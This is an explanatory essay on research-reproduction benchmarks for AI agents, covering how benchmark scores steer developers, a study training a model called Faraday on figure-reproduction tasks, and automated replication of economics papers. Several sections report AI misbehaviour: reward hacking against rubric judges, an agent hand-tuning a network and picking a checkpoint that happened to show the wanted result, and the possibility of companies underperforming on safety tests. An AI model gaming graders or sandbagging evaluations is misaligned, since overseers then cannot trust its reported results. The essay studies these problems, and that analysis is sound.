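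One reason for the difference is that a computer can check every step of a formal proof, which shows the agent when it is wrong. The agent can follow many bad leads without losing much, because it needs only one correct proof. People had also stated the conjecture precisely long before, so the system didn't have to decide what to prove.

Making a program faster is similar, as long as there is a reliable way to measure speed and quality. The measurements show whether the latest change helped, though they can't prove that a solution is the best possible one.

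Experiments rarely give such clear signals. A comparison on a dataset that is too small still produces a number. The agent has to judge whether the experiment tests the claim, and no program can fully check this. In a reproduction, comparing the result with the published one is only a partial check, because errors can cancel out, as in the antenna example.

Unlike original research, reproducing a paper can also require an agent to guess choices that the paper doesn't state. In the bird example, the agent has to guess the original learning rate, but in its own project it could choose any learning rate that works well and write it down. Some failures at reproduction come only from wrong guesses like this, so they are weak evidence about the quality of the agent's own experiments.

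To test the inference directly, researchers could give many agents the same research questions twice, once without the paper and once with it, and check whether the agents that reproduce the papers best also do the best original work. Unpublished papers would suit this test well because most are eventually published. Kirgis and colleagues used two such papers, and one of them, on the personality of language models, is already public. The agent that failed to match that study could now try to reproduce it.

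## How does a benchmark steer what developers work on?

A published benchmark can influence developers in five main ways. Companies compare scores when they launch a model, fix the failures the benchmark reveals, adapt their scaffolds to it, and build or buy similar tasks for training. Their own safety policies may also impose extra requirements for models that are good at research. There is good evidence that scores matter for publicity and scaffolds. The evidence about training is much weaker because developers rarely disclose which tasks they train on, so outsiders don't know how much reproduction benchmarks have changed the models themselves.

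### Scores at a launch

A company that releases a model usually publishes the model's scores next to those of its rivals. Customers can see where the model is behind, so the company has a reason to work on any test that competitors report. Qwen's table for Qwen3.8-Max compares five models on 31 tests, 12 of which cover coding agents. Qwen3.8-Max has the highest score on only one of those 12, the Code-Dev version of PaperBench, which grades code without running it.

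Alibaba (2026) used reproduction as a selling point in its launch announcement, saying that the model "reproduced published research experiments" and devised methods that outperformed the originals. Other companies emphasize other abilities. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, opens with scores of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks.

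Such scores can overstate a model's ability. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI warns that Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench may be too high because the model probably saw the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to take control of the program.

Launch tables also leave out qualities that are hard to test. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark) contrasted the model's high scores with complaints from experienced users in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, found the model very unstable and odd. These first impressions show that users care about things the scores don't cover, though they are too few to show that the model is worse than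 its scores suggest.

### Fixing what went wrong

Developers run benchmarks on models and scaffolds that are still in development and study the failures. Nadgir and colleagues describe a risk they call benchmark-specific adaptation. A developer who keeps testing against the same tasks may adjust the agent's instructions, tools, time limits, software installation, or error recovery until the agent suits that benchmark better than it suits the job in general.

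Many of these changes are also useful outside the benchmark. Suppose a developer notices that agents rebuilding the bird paper never check whether the network trained in the usual way reaches 81.0%. Teaching agents to make that check would raise their PaperBench scores and help with almost any paper. Teaching them to write reproduce.sh in the first five minutes, in case they run out of time, would also raise their scores but would be of little use to a scientist.

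Early experiments on PaperBench show that a fix that looks general may help only some models. The scaffold that stopped models from quitting early nearly doubled o1's score but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Agents from 2026 work for much longer, but little of that change is due to PaperBench, because customers also want agents that finish long jobs and many other tests penalize agents for giving up.

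### Adapting the scaffold

The effect of scaffolds is easier to measure, because researchers can keep the model the same and change only the software around it. On the repaired CORE-Bench, changing the scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score from 51.3% to 94.9%. Launch scores can depend on the scaffold just as much. According to Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own scaffold, at a cost of $19,000. With the benchmark's default scaffold, it scored 62.7% and cost $26,000.

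OpenAI's scaffold keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Those features would help with many long tasks, not only this benchmark. But it would be unfair to compare the higher score with that of a rival model tested with the default scaffold.

A developer can also try several scaffolds and report the best result. Qwen did this on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and disclosed it in a footnote. Even if two scaffolds are equally good, when each score has a random error with a standard deviation of σ, the higher score exceeds the true value by σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ. If σ is 3 points, that adds 1.7 points, which is enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

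Probably not much of the success on CORE-Bench came from adapting to it, since agents in Codex CLI did about as well on the additional tasks, mostly from other fields, that Nadgir and colleagues assembled. But those tasks have the same format, with packaged code and questions about its output. An agent tuned to the format would do well on both sets, so the result mainly rules out tuning to particular fields.

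### Similar tasks for training

A benchmark also shows what a useful training task might look like. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with a grader that can tell better attempts from worse ones, and PaperBench includes a detailed method for grading research code. A company that wants to train on such tasks can write new rubrics for papers outside the original 20, or pay someone else to do it.

On its page about PaperBench (2026), the data company Snorkel AI advertises PaperBench+, a collection of original reproduction tasks written by experts. Some tasks involve several papers, and Snorkel AI set the difficulty to challenge current models instead of those of 2024. The company calls the collection both a dataset and a benchmark, and presents it to leading AI developers as a test on which their models still have room to improve. It does not mention anyone training on the collection. PaperBench+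 is therefore evidence that PaperBench has influenced what vendors offer, but not that it has influenced any particular model.

According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-Max by reinforcement learning on tasks that varied in length, file complexity and scaffold. The rewards came from running code, judging text and images against rubrics, and having agents inspect the results. Reproduction benchmarks use all of these methods except judging images, so Alibaba could easily have included reproduction tasks, but it hasn't disclosed the training data that would show whether it did.

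### When research ability brings duties

AI companies also measure research ability for safety reasons. An AI system that could do much of the work of developing its successors might speed up progress so much that safety work couldn't keep up. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, therefore has a category called AI Self-Improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in this category needs stronger safeguards.

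Starace and colleagues suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could use PaperBench as a measure in their safety policies. OpenAI included it in the system card for GPT-5 in August 2025. A year later, in the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assessed self-improvement with five tests, none of which involves reproducing a paper.

| Test | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Finds the causes of 41 real problems in OpenAI's research experiments |
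| KernelGen 1P | Writes fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware |
| NanoGPT | Shortens the time needed to train a small language model on one H100 GPU |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improves an existing model's score on a chosen test within five hours |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solves 72 problems from machine-learning competitions |

OpenAI explains that it wanted realistic tasks for newer models. One of its older measures was nearly saturated, and another contained questions that turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions. The debugging test is closest to reproduction because the agent also has to find out why an experiment gives the wrong result. Experienced researchers had needed hours or days to fix these bugs. Astra solved 78.05% of them, still below the score that OpenAI treats as indicating High capability.

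GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High threshold in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra was the first model at that threshold to be released outside the company, and that it had the company's strongest safeguards so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists tests that count towards the High rating separately from tests that are only informative, so a test can appear in a system card without affecting the rating.

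Safety ratings can also depend on evidence other than fixed-score tests. In June 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5's ability to automate AI research by comparing it with Anthropic's own engineers and with the expected trend. Anthropic noted that the results of METR's outside testing were consistent with its assessment.

Under these policies, a high score on a safety test may bring extra work and expense, whereas a high score in a launch table attracts customers. A company that wanted to avoid the extra work and expense could choose tests its model is likely to fail, or put little effort into getting the model to perform well. OpenAI declared the threshold reached but released the model anyway, so the rating affected the safeguards more than the decision to build the model.

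The companies have stronger reasons to improve their models' research ability than scoring well on a public benchmark. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI would presumably train its models to run and debug experiments even if PaperBench did not exist.

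### Goodhart's law

People usually express the concern about steering as Goodhart's law. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The law covers two problems that need different remedies. A score can rise without the ability it is supposed to measure, for example because a model has memorized the answers. New test questions would reveal this. Or the ability may improve while others suffer because developers have less time for them, which only tests of the neglected abilities would reveal.

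SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix software bugs, is a well-documented case of the first problem. Its predecessor, SWE-bench, appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks, and the best model solved about 2% of them. In August 2024 OpenAI published the Verified version, made up of 500 of those tasks that people had checked, and GPT-4o solved 33%. SWE-bench Verified became one of the main scores in launch announcements, and by November 2025 the best reported result was about 81%.

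Three months later, OpenAI recommended dropping it because of faulty tasks and memorized solutions. By then, a small rise in the score could mean that a model had become better at programming or that it had memorized more of the answers.

SWE-bench Pro, the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, has problems too. Qwen's August 2026 table includes Pro but not Verified, and according to a footnote, the developers corrected faulty tasks before testing the models. On another coding test, they blocked commands that could download the program the agent was supposed to write. As agents improve, companies have to keep repairing the tests and closing loopholes.

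SWE-bench Verified can no longer distinguish good agents from slightly better ones, but agents did get better at programming. They also became much better at tests they had not seen and at paid work. The benchmark may have contributed to that progress by giving developers a concrete goal, although commercial demand for coding tools would have pushed them in the same direction.

PaperBench shares some of the conditions that led to this, because its papers and most of their code are public and the best Code-Dev scores are close to the ceiling. Scores on the full version have more room to improve.

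### Dividing 100 units of effort

Economists have a standard model for the second problem. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers who divide their attention between several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for one takes effort away from the others, and a fixed salary can work better than a bonus. For instance, teachers who are paid according to test scores may neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

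To apply this to a developer, suppose it has 100 units of effort to divide between two abilities. A benchmark measures the first, rebuilding published methods. Nothing measures the second, choosing good experiments. Each ability grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, so the first few units help more than later ones. If both abilities are equally important, the true value of the model is

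V = √m + √u

where m is the effort spent on the measured ability, u is the effort spent on the unmeasured one, and m + u = 100. An even split is best and gives 2√50, or 14.14.

Now suppose that customers and investors reward the measured ability three times as much. The developer will try to maximize

R = 3√m + √u

It gains by moving effort towards the measured ability until one more unit would earn the same in either place:

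3/(2√m) = 1/(2√u)

This means √m is three times √u, so m is nine times u. The developer spends 90 units on the measured ability and 10 on the other. The true value is now √90 + √10, or 12.65, which is 10.6% less than with an even split.

The loss is modest for such a lopsided split because the measured ability improves by 34%. But the unmeasured ability falls by 55%, so someone who needs a model that can choose good experiments would be much worse off than you would expect from the total. If the developer earned nothing for the unmeasured ability, it would put all 100 units into the measured one, and the total loss would be 29%.

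These figures compare the developer with an ideal one with the same total effort. But a benchmark can also attract effort from elsewhere, because a clear goal makes it easier to justify the expense or recruit people. With 125 units split 90 to 10, the true value is again 14.14, so a quarter more effort would fully make up for the bad split. The unmeasured ability would still be only half as high as with 100 units split evenly.

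### When one ability helps the other

The calculation assumes that work on one ability does nothing for the other. That is too pessimistic for research skills, since an agent that learns to find the bug in somebody else's experiment should also get better at finding bugs in its own. Suppose each unit of effort spent on one ability also counts as s units towards the other:

V = √(m + su) + √(u + sm)

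The developer still values the first term three times as much as the second. The table shows how it divides its effort and how much value it loses compared with the best possible split for the same s.

| Spillover s | Effort spent on the measured ability | Loss of true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10.6% |
| 0.10 | 99 | 10.6% |
| 0.25 | 100 | 5.1% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

A small spillover doesn't reduce the percentage loss, because the developer responds by putting even less effort directly into the second ability. Once the spillover, s, exceeds one ninth, the developer has already moved all its effort to the first ability, so any additional spillover reduces the loss. With a spillover of 0.5, the developer puts no effort into choosing experiments, yet that ability is as high as it would be with 50 units of effort and no spillover.

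Whether focusing on reproduction is harmful therefore depends heavily on the spillover, which nobody has measured. It is probably large for installing software, writing training code and tracking down errors. It may be much smaller for deciding whether an experiment was good enough to reject an idea, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to do. The real reward ratio is also unknown and may differ between companies. So we can use the model to explain when steering would do damage, but not to measure how much it has done.

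### What the two Qwen models show

Qwen's results look at first like a clear case of steering. Between Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max, the score on PaperBench Code-Dev rose by 28.2 points, while the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by 0.2. It would be tempting to conclude that Qwen had concentrated on reproducing papers and neglected scientific knowledge. Other rows of Qwen's table suggest a different explanation:

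| Test | What it covers | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Software engineering | 21.6 | 56.6 | +35.0 |
| FrontierSWE | Software engineering | 40.7 | 73.5 | +32.8 |
| PaperBench Code-Dev | Code for machine-learning papers | 64.8 | 93.0 | +28.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Changes to existing software | 60.6 | 67.7 | +7.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert questions from many fields | 41.4 | 43.6 | +2.2 |
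| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 92.4 | 92.6 | +0.2 |

Scores on GPQA Diamond had little room to rise. The older model scored 92.4%, the best of the five models scored 94.1%, and some of the remaining questions may have no correct answer. The test has 198 questions, so a change of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a question. A model could have learned a great deal of science without its score changing.

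Humanity's Last Exam is a better comparison because both models got more than half of it wrong. Scores on it also rose only slightly, which suggests that Qwen3.8-Max improved much more at long tasks with tools than at answering questions. But scores on the two software engineering tests at the top of the table rose even more than the PaperBench score, so a general emphasis on coding agents could explain most of the pattern. The model also improved broadly between the two versions. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, it rose from 47 to 58 on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from nine tests of economically useful work.

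GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam are also popular benchmarks. If reporting a benchmark's scores at model launches leads developers to work on it, they should have worked on these two as well. A fair test of this effect would compare PaperBench with an ability that no company reports scores for.

Two details do hint at something specific to PaperBench. It is the only coding test on which Qwen3.8-Max leads, and the model closed 80% of the gap between its predecessor's score and 100%, a larger share than on any other percentage-based test in the table. But it scored below both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on *PaperBenchX*. Deliberate work on PaperBench would produce this pattern.

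Several other causes would produce the same result. The model may have seen the original papers' code in training, or Qwen may have chosen a scaffold and judge that suited its own model. Claude Fable 5's score may also be too low. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic screened prompts to that model for certain topics, including AI model engineering, and that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered some of the flagged ones. PaperBench consists entirely of machine-learning papers, so the screening may have flagged some of its prompts. The screening can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol was also behind, but that model trailed by only 2.5 points.

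### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence would come from training two copies of a model in the same way, except that one practised on tasks resembling a benchmark. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They trained versions of one model with different amounts of data from the site. On a related test, the version with the most site data won more than twice as often as the version with none, but it did no better on a test of general knowledge.

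The study also found that Meta had tried 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, so at least one company put considerable effort into a public ranking. Training on data similar to the site's can also raise a model's score far more than its general ability. But Chatbot Arena rewards answers that people like, and those are probably easier to imitate than a working experiment.

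Older evidence from image recognition is more reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure for ImageNet, a benchmark researchers had competed on for years. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. The years of competition had therefore produced real improvements at that task. The study didn't examine whether researchers had neglected other tasks.

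New tests of the same kind can separate memory from ability in newer models. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra by building a version of ExploitBench from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so its lead didn't depend only on remembering old flaws. Doing the same for PaperBench would require new papers and new rubrics of similar difficulty.

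Without access to a developer's training data, researchers could compare companies that report PaperBench with companies that don't. They would need a private set of similar papers that no developer had seen. Suppose the models of companies that report PaperBench improve by 20 points on it and by 12 on the private papers, while the other companies' models improve by 14 and 11. The estimated effect of targeting the benchmark is then

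(20 − 12) − (14 − 11) = 5 points

Subtracting the private scores removes general progress in reproducing papers from the estimate, and subtracting the second group removes anything that makes the public papers easier for everyone, such as code that has spread across the internet. The estimate would still be too high if companies reported PaperBench only when their models did well on it. To avoid that, researchers would have to run all the models themselves and record in advance which companies had used the benchmark during development.

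## What happens when a model is trained to reproduce papers?

A small model trained on reproduction tasks became much better at them and outscored leading models even on papers from fields not covered by those tasks. The main scores come from the same AI judge that supplied the training reward, so it is less certain that people would rate the model's work as highly.

Faraday, a model trained to reproduce papers, comes from Inherent, a London company whose founders previously worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and the White House. The company announced $50 million in funding in May 2026, according to Tech.eu's *London-based AI lab Inherent emerges from stealth with $50m raise* (2026). In August, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) described Faraday and its training tasks, called Replica. Large developers rarely disclose whether they train on such tasks,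 so the paper gives an unusually clear view of how this training works.

### 310 missing figures

Falck and colleagues created tasks from 100 well-known papers by hiding one results figure at a time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro located the figures and deleted them from the PDFs, and the researchers then checked every task by hand. Each paper yielded 1 to 13 tasks. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers published between 1990 and 2026, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as chemistry and weather forecasting.

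The agent gets the rest of the paper, the figure's caption, internet access, one hour and a seventh of an Nvidia H200 GPU. It has to recreate the figure by running the experiment, and explain what it did in a short report. It may not download the original paper or use code written for it.

The agent often rebuilds the experiment on a reduced scale, since many modern experiments don't fit into an hour on part of a GPU. Its instructions are to build the most faithful smaller version. With the bird paper, an agent might train both networks on a tenth of the recordings. Neither would reach its published accuracy, but the new training method should still give the higher accuracy. The agent has to decide what it can cut without losing the comparison the figure shows.

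A program can't grade such work by comparing numbers, so Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task. It doesn't see the hidden figure, which keeps the rubric focused on the paper's claims instead of details like axis ranges. The judge is GPT-5.5 running in Codex. It does see the figure, and it has ten minutes to read the agent's files and logs and rerun code if necessary. It gives five scores between 0 and 1, for

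- resemblance to the original figure,
- support for the paper's claim,
- faithfulness to the paper's method,
- use of the available time and computing power, and
- scientific integrity.

The average of the five is the reward. The agent never sees the rubric.

### One training update

Inherent trained the model with a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. For each update, the model makes eight attempts at each of ten tasks. The update then makes the model more likely to repeat choices from the better attempts and less likely to repeat those from the worse ones.

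Suppose the model makes only four attempts at a figure from the bird paper and gets these invented scores. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the average score of the other three.

| Attempt | Score | Average of the others | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains both networks several times | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| Trains both networks once | 0.60 | 0.47 | +0.13 |
| Trains only the new network | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
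| Draws the curves without training anything | 0.10 | 0.63 | −0.53 |

The update pushes the model towards the first two attempts and away from the last. It does neither for the third. Because the update depends only on differences between the scores, the model would have learned nothing from this task if all four attempts had scored 0.80.

The judge's scores vary between readings, so Falck and colleagues average the scores from three readings. The 0.80 might be the average of 0.76, 0.85 and 0.79.

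The judge also divides the credit among the agent's turns, the steps in which the agent writes something or uses a tool. Otherwise, a good final score would reinforce every decision in the attempt equally, including the bad ones.

| Turn | Tokens | Weight | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides to train both networks on a tenth of the recordings | 200 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Writes out the coding instructions | 600 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
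| Notices that the usual network does too badly and orders a check | 200 | 1.5 | 0.60 |

The average over all 1,000 tokens is still 0.40, so the weights change which decisions the update reinforces but not its overall strength. In a below-average attempt, the weights determine which turns the update discourages most.

Both refinements were added after roughly 490 of the 659 updates. Until then, the judge read each attempt once and every turn got equal credit. When Falck and colleagues removed the turn weights from a late version of the model, training collapsed after about 50 more updates. So the weights seem to have kept the later stages stable, although the earlier ones had worked without them.

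At 80 attempts per update, the whole run would come to about 53,000 attempts, or nearly 220 for each training task.

### A small model directing a large one

Faraday started as Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. It plans the experiments and, as instructed, delegates the coding to another agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex. It then examines what GPT-5.5 returns and decides what to do next. Falck and colleagues cite an estimate of 5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, which would make it nearly 200 times as large as Faraday.

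Before training, the small Qwen model with GPT-5.5 as its coding tool scored lower than any other agent in the comparison, including GPT-5.5 working alone. Access to a strong coding agent therefore can't explain Faraday's later scores. The untrained model probably gave poor instructions, and training improved them.

One task was to reproduce a figure of a neural network that had learned to produce a regular on-off signal. The network didn't learn at first. Faraday's coding agent started to set the network's values by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network towards the signal through its starting values and extra training goals, then picked a saved version that happened to show the right result. Falck and colleagues chose this example from the tasks where Faraday had its largest leads, so it doesn't show how Faraday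 usually compares.

### Results on new papers

Each agent tried every task eight times. Faraday's average score was higher than those of both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. Three equally good agents would each come first on about a third of the tasks, so both figures are well above chance. On the test tasks, Faraday's mean score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

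The 73% is weak evidence of general skill, because Faraday was trained on exactly those tasks. The 60% is stronger evidence, because the test papers come from other fields, so the model must have learned something more general than how to redraw particular figures. But the test tasks had the same format, time limit and judge as the training tasks, so they show that the training carried over to new subjects, but not that it would carry over to a different kind of reproduction test. Falck and colleagues don't report a PaperBench score, and suggest that Faraday may need a wider range of training tasks before it can be tested on it.

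Faraday and Claude also attempted eight larger tasks, with up to eight hours and eight powerful GPUs for each task. Faraday scored higher on five of them. Each agent had only one attempt per task, and if the two were equally good, Faraday would still score higher on at least five tasks 36% of the time.

They also tested Faraday on papers that don't exist. To make them, Claude Opus 4.8 altered ten real papers in two ways each. One version kept the claim but changed the data, and the other kept the setting but changed the claim, usually to its opposite. For the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks, one version used images of clothing instead of handwritten digits. The other stated that a correction step in Adam was unnecessary, although the real paper shows it to be important. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 altered tasks.

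Remembering the published figures would help little here, so the result is good evidence that Faraday doesn't depend on memory. Scores on the reversed claims are harder to interpret. If the original claim is true, an honestly run experiment should contradict the altered paper. A high score could then mean that the agent reported the contradiction carefully, or that it found a way to produce the false result. Falck and colleagues caution that they never validated the judge on these tasks.

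### Could a better prompt do the same?

Falck and colleagues tested whether better instructions could replace training, which is expensive. In each of 24 rounds, GPT-5.5 made eight attempts at each of ten training tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote GPT-5.5's prompt after reading the attempts and the judge's feedback. The final prompt scored hardly better than the original.

Agents may have been losing points by stopping early. According to the prompt, they kept handing in their work after 12 to 20 minutes, with more than 40 minutes left. Faraday's lead over the other agents was largest in how thoroughly it experimented and how well its results supported the paper's claim, so some of that lead may come simply from working longer.

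The comparison was unequal because Faraday went through the training tasks about 27 times, while the prompt went through them about once. The experiment shows that one reasonable attempt at prompting failed, but it doesn't rule out that another prompt could close the gap.

### The same judge for training and testing

Faraday was trained throughout to earn high scores from GPT-5.5, which also graded the final comparison. Claude and the GPT-5.5 agent had no such training, so an unknown part of Faraday's lead could come from being trained on this judge's scores.

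*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking here means that training increases the bias in the score instead of the quality of the work. Averaging three readings reduces only the noise, and comparing attempts at the same task removes only bias that is equal for all of them. Bias that favours some attempts over others remains, such as undeserved credit for long reports or extra charts, and training will reinforce whatever earns that credit.

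In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions, with one language model as the judge. They measured how much of the credit was undeserved by having three stronger models from different companies regrade the answers. With a weak judge and medical questions, the share of newly earned credit that all three graders rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

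Some problems remained even with a better judge. The three graders preferred the trained model's medical answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78% when they compared the answers without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to including something and very little to avoiding errors.

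That study graded written answers, whereas Faraday's judge can also inspect the code and run it, so its scores should be harder to inflate. But the study shows why a different grader should confirm any gain in the training judge's scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a routine check, in which a stronger judge from another model family regrades the model's work every 20 updates. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the second judge's don't, the model is learning to raise its score without doing better work.

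Falck and colleagues don't report such a check for Faraday. Regrading the 1,632 attempts by Faraday, Claude and GPT-5.5 in the final test would take little work. A judge from another company would be especially useful for the comparison with Claude, because GPT-5.5 wrote most of Faraday's code and might favour its own style. That bias would matter less in the comparison with GPT-5.5 alone, where the same model wrote the code on both sides.

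### What human experts thought

People provide the only outside check on the judge. In the first of two studies, 19 experts with or working towards a PhD ranked six attempts at the same figure, without knowing which agent had made them. Falck and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

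| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings by the judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| The judge and a person | 0.19 | about 60% |
| A simpler judge without task-specific rubrics, and a person | 0.15 | about 58% |

The judge is much more consistent than people are, but its judgments are not very close to theirs. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the experts often disagreed with each other, but the judge agreed with a typical expert less often than two experts agreed with each other. A judge that captured what the experts had in common should agree more often than that, because it would have no personal quirks of its own.

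The ten tasks in this study were unusually hard to rank. Falck and colleagues selected them because the two AI judges disagreed about them, so the judges probably agree with people more often on ordinary tasks. When the judges disagreed, people sided with the judge that used task-specific rubrics in 63% of cases, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

In the second study, 11 experts ranked sets of three attempts, one each by Faraday, Claude and GPT-5.5. They put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings (71%), when chance would give about a third. But the study included only sets in which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 points above both rivals, and Faraday's average lead over Claude on the test tasks was at most about 0.06 points. The result shows that people usually agree with the judge when it gives Faraday a large lead. It doesn't show what they would think of a typical attempt,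 as Falck and colleagues point out. Finding that out would require a random sample of attempts.

The result counts against the worst possibility, that Faraday had learned only tricks that people would detect. If that were true, experts who could read the code and logs should have rejected the attempts with the most inflated scores.

### Does judging the whole attempt reduce cheating?

Falck and colleagues suggest that their kind of reward may reduce a model's incentive to cheat. A program that checks answers needs a definition of success set in advance, which gives the model a fixed target to exploit. They argue that a judge looking back over a whole attempt is "a moving target", but say it is not yet known whether this works on a larger scale.

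If a program set the reward by comparing the new figure with the original, the model's best strategy would be to draw matching curves without running the experiment. A judge that reads the code can detect this.

But the grading changes less than the argument implies, because each task has a rubric and the same judge model applies it throughout training. With nearly 220 scored attempts per task, Faraday could learn what the judge tends to miss without seeing the rubric.

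The results don't show a clear benefit either. On the training tasks, Faraday's integrity scores were about the same as Claude's. Even if they had been higher, the timing of the judgement might not have been the reason, because integrity was one of the five things the judge rewarded and Faraday's instructions warned that made-up results would score zero. To test the claim, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one rewarded by a program and the other by a judge, and have people count how often each cheats.

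More training tasks could also make honesty harder to reward. Falck and colleagues estimate that three machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 tasks a year, but some of those papers will contain results that nobody can reproduce. An agent that honestly fails to recreate a wrong figure might then score lower than one that fudges it. This is mostly not a problem with famous papers, but the researchers acknowledge that a larger collection would need judges that can recognise a false result.

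### Rewards from measured results

Researchers can reward measurable results instead of relying on a judge's opinion. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Scientist World*, did this at Princeton University in November. AI agents first reproduced the main method of each of 1,000 papers, usually on a smaller scale. Each reproduced method then became a baseline, and a new method's score depended on how much it improved on the baseline's measured results, such as accuracy. *PaperGym* (2026) also turns papers into training tasks, 20,000 in total, but it trains models to write research plans, not to run experiments.

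Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model less than a third of Faraday's size, to propose ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol turned each idea into code and tested it on ten papers that Qwen3-8B hadn't trained on. A score of 0 means the idea did as well as the paper's method, and 100 is roughly the size of a typical change achieved by leading models.

| Stage | Median score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 41 |
| After imitating examples from other models' work | 84 |
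| After reinforcement learning on measured results | 106 |

About two thirds of the gain came from imitation, before reinforcement learning began. The reinforcement learning used 1,500 ideas that had already been tested, which saved resources but meant that the model couldn't try new ideas of its own during training. With ten papers, the size of the gain from each stage is also uncertain.

A model can't raise a measured reward through flattery, but it can still game it, for example by tuning a method to the test data. Lu and colleagues therefore keep half of each evaluation hidden. Their approach also needs a number that should go up or down. Many of Replica's figures have no such number, because they are judged on whether a pattern appears and whether the experiment behind it was a fair test.

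## Is it good to push models towards reproducing research?

Agents that reproduce papers well would let scientists check far more published work than they can by hand. But the same skill speeds up AI development, and it could help someone rebuild a tool that its makers have restricted. Benchmark makers can reduce these risks and keep much of the benefit, though every way of doing so has a drawback.

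### Checking a whole field

Many economics journals require authors to publish a replication package with the data and code behind their article. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model work through 4,452 packages from five leading journals. Many earlier large studies of reproducibility covered only dozens or hundreds of articles.

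The workflow reruns the original calculations and looks for discrepancies with the published findings. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, 78% of the total.

A 78% flag rate doesn't mean that 78% of the conclusions are wrong. Suppose an article and its appendix report 200 numbers, and one mismatch is enough for a flag. If each number independently had a 0.75% chance of differing from the recalculated one, 78% of articles would get a flag. A wrong digit in an appendix matters much less than a wrong main result, but the flag rate counts them equally.

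Schwartz and colleagues also tested how far results depend on small amounts of data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Some of these changes may be harmless, because an estimate close to zero can easily double. For example, an effect that goes from 0.01 to 0.03 has changed by 200% but may still be negligible.

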